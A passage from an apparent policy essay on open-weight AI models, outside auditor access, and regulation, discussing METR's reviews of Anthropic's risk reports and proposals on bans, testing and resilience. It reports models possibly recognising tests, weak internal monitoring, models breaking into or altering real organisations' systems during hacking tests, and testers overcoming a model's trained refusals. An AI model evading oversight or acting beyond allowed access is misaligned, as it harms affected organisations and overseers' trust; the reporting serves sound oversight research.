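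The European Union comes closest to a legal right of access. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or by other means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. But a university researcher or journalist cannot use the Commission's powers.

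The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, goes further for outside evaluators. Signatories promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules and publish what they find. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. The code also counts publishing the weights as one way to provide the access. However, each company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the code's requirement of "appropriate" access can be interpreted in many ways.

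American laws require less. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to hire any. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which the law defines mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face breach did not meet that definition. New York City requires independent bias audits, but only of automated hiring tools. Members of Congress have proposed audits for the leading AI companies.

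### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's recent work for Anthropic shows what auditors can learn from different kinds of access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the danger from its own models, including some it had not released. One part considered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would make good behaviour during tests weaker evidence.

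*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict on October 20. The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had removed from the public version. They had no other evidence from the company and called their review "relatively lightweight". They did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced on October 15, because they had agreed to the work before then.

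Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment had been low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. That reason becomes weaker with each more capable model. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

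After reading the examples withheld from the published report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider could not have discovered this by testing Claude through an API, or by examining its weights if they had been published, because the weakness was in how Anthropic watched its models.

The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but with only the report, they could not check that the evidence was complete or repeat the company's tests. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. So the review supports a low estimate of the risk in July, but it does not show that the models were aligned or that Anthropic would have noticed if they weren't.

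Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or removed any part of it, but did neither. After receiving the company's comments, METR changed some details but none of its conclusions.

An earlier review shows that reviewers can still catch mistakes by reading documents. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based the claim partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

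METR had far more access for its next assessment but could tell the public less about what it had seen. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

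METR could publish its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and list much of what was missing. Readers therefore learned that METR and Anthropic might disagree about the threshold, but they could not examine most of the evidence to decide who was right. By contrast, when researchers reported that a Meta model had memorised whole books, anyone with the hardware could download the model and check the claim.

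### Which of the critics' aims access can meet

The table's entries hold if each form of access works as intended and the developer chooses who gets the deeper forms. "Protected API" means API access with both of Longpre and colleagues' safe harbours.

| Aim | Ordinary API | Protected API | Supervised access to internals | Documents and training records | Open weights | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
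| Repeating a published claim | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Testing by people the developer did not choose | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Examining internals | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Examining training data | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Tracking failures in use | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Avoiding dependence on one supplier | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

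**Checking a published claim.** Even with a safe harbour, API users can repeat a test only until the company retires that version of the model. A supervised auditor can test the exact version a claim describes, but other people cannot repeat the auditor's work. Documents can show that a survey was miscounted, but they don't let anyone run the survey again. Open weights let anyone with enough computing power repeat a test of the model, and full openness also lets them check claims about its training.

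Anyone can open an ordinary account and test a model's outputs, but the company can close the account. A safe harbour for good-faith research removes most of that threat, provided the company cannot decide alone who is acting in good faith. Critics can then test outputs without the company's approval. However, the developer still chooses who gets access to the model's internals and company records. Without public release, which lets anyone download the model, only a law could change that.

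**Examining internals.** Ordinary and protected APIs may return the probabilities of a few words, which is far too little for examining a model's internals. Records describe how a company trained a model but do not contain the model's activations. Supervised access can be as good as a download for this purpose if auditors have enough time and are free to run their own experiments. Open weights are enough for the examination itself, though training data and code help researchers interpret what they find.

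**Examining training data.** The book study used the models' full probabilities to identify some training texts. Supervised auditors could also calculate these probabilities, but API customers usually can't. Searching the data itself requires the company's records or a published copy. A fully open model whose developer published only a description of the data would get a "Partly".

**Tracking failures in use.** An auditor inside the company can do this better than someone who has downloaded the model. Anyone with access to a model can try to reproduce a failure that a user has reported, which is why most of the row is marked "Partly". But only records of real use show how often failures happen, and a hospital that runs an open-weight model has such records only for its own patients.

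An episode at Anthropic shows the value of such records. In July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. A wrong setting had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and missed some. They found the missing transcripts in August while assembling evidence that METR had requested, and identified a fourth incident before METR had read any of the material. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

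Giving auditors access does not make customers less dependent on a supplier that might raise prices or withdraw a model. Open weights reduce that dependence only partly, because customers still need chips and someone to train the next model. Full openness adds little for most customers, since few organisations could afford to train a successor.

### Who chooses the auditors

An auditor who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

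Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. That addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest, but not evaluators' fear of losing access.

The fear does not seem to have silenced METR, which has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once. But the fear could still influence less visible decisions, such as which questions METR asks. Auditors also have their own interests. METR studies catastrophic risks, so a critic who wants to know how often a model misreads medical records may learn nothing from its reports, however independent they are.

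One way to keep AI developers from choosing friendly auditors or dropping hostile ones is to have someone else select the auditors. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators decide which researchers qualify for data from the largest online platforms, and the platforms then have to provide it. A similar law for AI could require developers to admit qualified researchers, including people who study bias or medical errors, and pay them from a fund that every large developer contributes to.

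No single evaluator is likely to satisfy everyone, which is a reason to give access to several with different backers. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes attacks on some private evaluators over their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes.

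### What auditors may publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. In private, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors.

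This fear has some basis, because a description of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research could show a competitor which methods work. That description is also the best evidence of how fast the danger is growing, so a rule that protects every trade secret will hide some of what the public most needs to know. A source told Reuters that this overlap had led to arguments and redactions.

A veto is worse than a right to remove details, because the public may never hear of a review that a company blocks. Anthropic didn't use its veto in October, but readers know this only because the review appeared. The terms of the November assessment were better, since METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its findings depended on that evidence. An auditor who sees the full text can also judge whether a company had good reason to remove something, as METR (2026) did in March when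 it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. Contracts could go further and send disputes to an independent arbiter, or let auditors publish the removed evidence after a year or two, when it would be less useful to competitors.

### How few people can take part

Auditors inside a large AI company have to rely on AI tools, possibly including the models they are there to assess, because the company produces more than they can read. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and used Claude to review them. If METR's six employees had each read one flagged transcript a minute for eight hours a day, they would have needed about 13 years of working days.

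Larger numbers can make up for shallower access. Suppose each outside group that tests a model through an API has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw, while an embedded team has a 50% chance. If the groups work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

Fourteen groups would be slightly more likely than the embedded team to find the flaw, and 100 groups would find it more than 99% of the time. The calculation overestimates the outside groups' chances if they all use similar methods, because they will then tend to miss the same flaws. It also doesn't apply to flaws that no one can find through an API, such as weak monitoring inside the company.

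The companies' worries about secrecy could worsen the shortage of auditors. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Research APIs would help, because a developer could open them to hundreds of university groups without hosting them on site. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. If an embedded team published its tests, many other people could run them on later models through an ordinary API.

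### The security risk of deep access

Each person who can reach a model's weights is another person who might steal them or fall for a hacker's trick. If someone copied and shared the weights, the result would be much the same as a public release, except that nobody would have planned for it. Deep access is therefore riskier than no access, but much safer than publication, which gives the weights to everyone. People who favour publishing a model cannot consistently reject deep access to it because the weights might leak.

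Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal protections. Auditors can work on the company's premises or sign confidentiality agreements like those in other industries. They can also run experiments remotely on the developer's computers and get back only the results. Government statistics agencies already let researchers analyse confidential tax and census records in secure facilities, where staff check what the researchers take away.

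A limit on how much data can leave such a facility would make stealing the weights slow. If the facility released no more than 1 gigabyte of results a day, copying the 1.4 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3 would take 1,400 days, or almost four years. The developer could also watch for attempts during that time.

These limits do not protect everything. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary API access lets people copy some of a model's abilities or extract its training data. A research API that returned activations might make this easier, so the developer would still need to know who was using it and how much data they took.

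A developer could also cheat by giving auditors at a remote facility a safer model than the one it sells. To prevent this, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that would change if anyone altered them. An independent operator of the facility could then confirm that auditors and customers were using the same model. This would work only if the operator could also inspect the servers that customers use, and a company could refuse that access unless the law required it.

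### Models that developers will not publish

Companies usually don't release the weights of their strongest models. Anthropic is not going to publish the weights of Mythos, so without access for auditors there would realistically be no outside check on the model's internals. Some of the models in Anthropic's August risk report were not available even through an API. *Model access for third-parties*, a post on an AI safety forum, warns that the gap between the models that companies use internally and those that outsiders can use may grow. It calls for giving safety researchers and auditors the same models as the companies' own staff, partly so that they can use them for safety work.

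Open-weight models can't close this gap while they are less capable than closed ones, but they let far more people practise the methods that auditors need. A university group could develop a test for deception on Kimi K3.1 Pro and publish it, and METR could then run the test on a model that no one else outside Anthropic has seen.

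## What rules each side wants and where the two groups do not divide

No government can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so proposed rules either bind the developer before release or protect the people and systems a released model might harm. The proposals range from no special limits to a ban, and governments could combine several of them. Their supporters do not divide neatly into reliability critics and catastrophic-risk advocates. The most serious threat of a ban in 2026 came from American officials worried mainly about China.

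### How the proposals work

The least restrictive policy treats weights much like other software. Hacking and fraud stay illegal, but developers can publish weights without permission. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of July 24, asks the US government to avoid premature restrictions and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights.

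Resilience is society's capacity to withstand misuse and recover from it. A government could pay experts to find and repair flaws in hospital software, for example, or have DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. These defences work the same way whichever model an attacker uses.

Mandatory testing would require developers to check powerful models for dangerous abilities before release. Most versions also let a regulator stop a release, because the tests change little unless someone can act on a bad result.

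Staged release starts with a few users and adds more as evidence of safety builds up. *Beyond the Binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes letting anyone download most models. Models above a danger threshold would go only to researchers with checked credentials, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people could use those models in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. If a single vetted researcher leaked the weights, the model would become public. The paper accepts that some models might never become safe enough to publish. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI staged the release of a closed model, GPT-5.6, in June 2026 by first offering it only to organisations the government had vetted.

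Export controls can apply to chips or to weights. Chip controls make it harder for foreign developers to train strong models. Controls on weights are hard to combine with open release because, as Just Security points out, the developer would have to check who its users were. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 covered some closed models' weights but exempted published ones, according to *The open weight paradox*, a LessWrong post. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, the Harvard Law Review blog notes.

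A ban could cover all open-weight models, those from certain countries, or those that fail a safety test. In July 2026, American officials considered banning models from certain countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls banning open models a terrible idea but would outlaw any model, open or closed, that failed its tests.

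| Proposal | Supporters | Harm it targets | Reach over foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special limits | Signatories of the industry letter | Concentrated power and high prices | Does not try to bind them |
| Resilience | Narayanan and Kapoor | Misuse of any model | Works without binding them |
| Tests for every powerful model | Amodei, MacCarthy | Misuse and loss of control | Needs an international agreement or pressure through market access |
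| Staged release | *Beyond the Binary* | Misuse before defences are ready | Depends on the developer or its government |
| Export controls on chips | Amodei | Authoritarian states overtaking the US | Can slow training but not stop publication |
| Ban on Chinese models | Some US officials | Dependence on China and alleged copying of US models | Cuts off American customers only |
| Ban on models that fail tests | MacCarthy | Misuse and loss of control | Reaches American hosts and cloud companies |

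### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harms, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A release limit usually does at least the first two, since it stops a developer from publishing a tool that someone else might misuse.

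Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits cause only a few months' delay. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent ingredient. Its core techniques are well known, and rivals, especially states, can match the leading models within months. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chip export controls modest and reasonable, but think they do far less to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

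They also expect the limits to escalate. A government determined to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation would have to restrict open weights, then API access, and eventually what research people may share. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of limits where they would stop, and whether they would, for instance, restrict the movement of researchers between countries.

The essay gives two examples of governments going too far. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. It later dropped the restrictions, partly because of court rulings, and encryption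 became the basis of online banking and shopping. But the authors acknowledge that people have sometimes accepted greater government powers, as they did after terrorists began using dynamite.

Finally, they call release limits brittle because the defence depends on one chokepoint. If someone discovers a much cheaper way to train models, the limits could fail suddenly, and the damage will be greater if nobody has strengthened hospitals and power grids by then.

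Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for resilience comes from computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major shopping sites. Defenders responded with better software updates, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws rather than restrictions on access to computers. Programs that find flaws at a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and defenders came to rely on them. In biology, attackers need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps.

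They concede that schools, hospitals and small government agencies will probably face real danger, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They also concede that voluntary tests before release, done well, could give defenders more time.

The essay's explanation of why governments have neglected resilience creates a problem for its argument. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the authors say the US federal government is bad at. Ordering one AI company to do something is much easier. A country that rejected release limits in favour of resilience might therefore get neither.

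### What a five-month delay can achieve

Suppose a new model can break into a common type of hospital software. Its developer tells the software's maker immediately but waits five months before publishing the weights. In the worst case, criminals attack every hospital on the day of publication and do all the damage at once. The delay then helps only the hospitals that can install a fix within five months, and the rest suffer the same attack later than they otherwise would have.

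Even in this case the delay can help a lot, because hospitals install the repair at different speeds. If there are 1,000 hospitals and 100 install it each month, waiting five months to publish reduces the number exposed from 1,000 to 500.

Many crimes are also spread out over time. If criminals keep attacking until a hospital installs the repair, the harm depends on how long the hospital is exposed:

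months exposed = repair time − delay, or zero if the delay is longer

| Time needed for repair | Exposure if published now | Exposure after a five-month delay | Share of exposure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 0 | 100% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 7 months | 42% |
| 36 months | 36 months | 31 months | 14% |

These figures assume that hospitals start work at once. If they ignore the warning until the weights come out, delaying the release only postpones the harm, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want the investment to come first.

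The strongest argument for delaying open-weight releases is that resilience may depend on it. Some flaws are so hard to find that defenders need a powerful model to look for them, and they need it before attackers have one as good. Anthropic used Mythos Preview this way. If limits delay every open-weight model by five months, defenders get five more months to prepare for each new ability for as long as the limits hold. The developer may also learn during the delay that the model is more dangerous than it thought, while it can still decide not to publish it. A government may be able to impose a delay within weeks, whereas strengthening every hospital's defenses takes years.

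Biology is harder for both approaches. In a post Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, and that defending against it would take years even in the best case. If the defence took three years, a five-month delay would still leave people exposed for 31 months. Someone who accepts Amodei's estimate should want much longer limits on the most dangerous models, or ways to stop attackers from getting the materials. Screening DNA orders could begin long before a vaccine was ready, but one missed order might be enough for an attack.

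### Rules for foreign developers

A government can impose a delay only on developers under its jurisdiction. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a rule binding only American companies would not have delayed GLM-5.3. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push users in other countries towards Chinese models, probably without slowing China.

MacCarthy thinks American law could still restrict a foreign model. Attackers would have to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban could cover all of these. The model might remain available on the dark web, but ordinary companies would avoid it.

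Such a ban would work well against businesses and casual users, but much less well against a determined group. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), from a German AI news site, reports that even the smallest usable version of GLM-5.3 needs 217 gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for a computer, but the file would fit on a cheap portable drive, and people who already have a copy can pass it on without Hugging Face. Amodei objects to banning American businesses from using Chinese models for a related reason. He argues that the people most likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses.

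MacCarthy accepts that companies and servers outside American jurisdiction are the real difficulty, and wants the US to negotiate with China, using access to the American market as leverage. Amodei also says testing has to be global to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too.

China's government could do more than Washington to limit open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI as well as security and control. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance these goals. Open models win Chinese companies users and goodwill abroad, but attackers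 could also turn a model that is good at hacking against Chinese targets.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back its weights until August 28. According to KIberblick, the company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more safeguards first. A researcher at Concordia AI, which has worked with Z.ai on risk management, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

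A two-week delay could have helped browser makers, who release updates every week, if Z.ai had told them about flaws in time. It was much too short for most hospitals. The delay also didn't limit the model to trusted users, because subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use it, as *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and Anthropic's testers later overcame them. The delay probably gave the public little protection, but it set a precedent of a Chinese company publicly treating its model's abilities as a reason to wait.

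### The US review programme

The Trump administration's review of advanced models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. A June executive order called for voluntary government testing before release, and officials showed companies the resulting framework on August 4 without publishing it. Three unnamed people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

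The exact scope of Trump's AI framework is uncertain. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models "once they've been released", which could still allow testing before release. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that officials called open-weight models exempt for now but were considering including them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reports that in mid-October the framework was still secret and its coverage unclear.

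The word "voluntary" may also be misleading, since MacCarthy says companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or some other intervention, as Anthropic had already experienced in June. Yet an exemption has not satisfied all open-source developers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies worry about the influence of the few large firms that joined discussions of the framework.

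MacCarthy's best argument against the exemption concerns Meta. Meta disclosed on August 5 that a testing company's mistake had let its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during a hacking test, and that the model had altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. If the exemption works as reported, the government would review the closed model but not the open-weight one, even though Meta could withdraw only the closed model.

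Testers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and measure what the altered model can do, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. Tests can therefore be useful despite the common objection that they are pointless because users can remove the safeguards. The government already tests some open-weight models after release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights came out. The assessment was useful to defenders but came too late to affect Z.ai's decision to release the model.

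### Later agreements and bills

On September 29, six companies signed the White House accord on working with outside auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December the government gave them until December 31 to hire the auditors, with no penalty for missing the deadline. Meta and Nvidia publish weights, but none of the Chinese developers signed.

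*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals for stronger rules that Congress is considering. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and set safety standards, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards.

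If these powers covered open-weight models, approval before release would matter much more than an order to withdraw a model. The powers could also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

Other lawmakers want to encourage open weights. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reported on December 2 that the Business Software Alliance had asked Congress to protect access, citing lower costs.

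### The 2023 and 2026 letters

On October 31, 2023, just before an international AI safety summit in Britain, Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The statement acknowledged that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It called for independent research, public accountability and lower barriers for new developers.

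The July 2026 letter makes some of the same points about scrutiny, but gives more space to competition, customers' control over their data and American leadership. More than 270 companies and organisations, including Mozilla, had signed it by August 3, whereas the signatories of the 2023 statement were individuals.

Many of the companies that signed the open-weights letter stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models. Software companies such as Uber and Spotify can buy AI more cheaply when developers compete. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That is true only if Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had offered through an API since July 9, is excluded.

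OpenAI and Google signed a day or two later, although they sell closed models. Just before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed OpenAI on the other side. Signing required little of OpenAI, since the letter did not ask companies to publish their best models.

These interests make the letter weak evidence of what reliability critics want, though they don't make its arguments wrong. Among those critics, Marcus says weights without training data reveal too little, and Whittaker doubts open weights reduce the largest companies' power. The letter also claims that openness helps defenders, but that depends on how quickly they can fix the flaws a model finds.

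### Amodei's position on a ban

Anthropic was the only leading American AI developer that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied in the July 27 post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights. He ranks misuse and loss of control second.

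Amodei asks for three measures instead of a ban: tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. Amodei wants to use the tests to determine whether open-weight models are more dangerous, rather than assume it in advance.

The effect of this policy depends on what happens when a model fails. In June, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, according to Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota. Together, the two proposals would allow most open-weight models but could stop the strongest. A government that applied the standard Anthropic used for Mythos Preview might well have blocked the release of GLM-5.3's weights, since the two models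 are about equally good at hacking. Amodei can truthfully deny seeking a ban on open weights while supporting a rule that would keep some important open-weight models off the market.

Anthropic's business would benefit from much of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) calls distillation the most commercially charged part of Amodei's position, since Anthropic accuses competitors of copying its models this way. The industry letter defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for targeted rules against unlawful uses. Large companies can also afford tests more easily than small ones, though exempting weaker models would reduce that advantage.

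### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander fears AI takeover but is neutral about open weights. Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that most AI safety organisations have also stayed quietly neutral, and knows of none that make open weights central to their campaigns. A few have proposed policies that would rule out open weights, but only as a side effect. Alexander acknowledges that this is one well-connected writer's impression and not a survey.

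Alexander doubts that open weights can last, but would put off a ban until a small disaster prompts the government to act. One reason is that a campaign for a ban now would probably fail, because the coalition for open weights is strong and convinced it is right. Alexander wants safety advocates to say honestly what they expect, including when a policy they support would harm open weights.

Alexander would be shocked if defenders avoided even a small disaster, but thinks they might, and that the possible benefits of open weights justify letting them try.

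Waiting is riskier with biological attacks than with hacking. Alexander expects AI to make biological attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would make an early warning more likely. But more frequent attacks would also mean more chances that the first serious one is very large.

### Hinton, Bengio and campaigners for strict limits

Some people who fear catastrophe do oppose publishing powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton has compared releasing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. He argues that training such a model costs too much for most criminals, but retraining a published one is cheap. In effect, he treats the finished weights as AI's equivalent of enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a rival developer can produce equally good weights within months, which no one can do with uranium. The strength of that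 answer depends on whether the rival will also publish its weights.

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, a computer science prize, with Hinton and LeCun. He has said that open release has brought large benefits, but that some future models may be too dangerous to publish and that companies should not make that decision alone. The three disagree about open weights. Hinton and Bengio both fear catastrophe but differ on how far to restrict release, while LeCun signed Mozilla's statement.

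Campaigners have also targeted open weights directly. In September 2023, Holly Elmore, who went on to lead the campaign group PauseAI US, organised a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office against what the protesters called "irreversible proliferation". But PauseAI's main demand is an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems, open or closed. A halt would prevent stronger open-weight models without singling them out, which fits Alexander's description of open weights as collateral damage.

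Even support for slowing AI down doesn't reliably predict a person's or company's view of open weights. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government on July 28, 2026, to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A few days earlier, OpenAI had signed the letter defending open weights.

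Narayanan and Kapoor say that people on both sides of their dispute with Thompson support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with Amodei that tests before release can be useful. If a strong open-weight model failed those tests, Amodei would let the government block it, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect its abilities to spread within months anyway and would want defenders to use those months to prepare.
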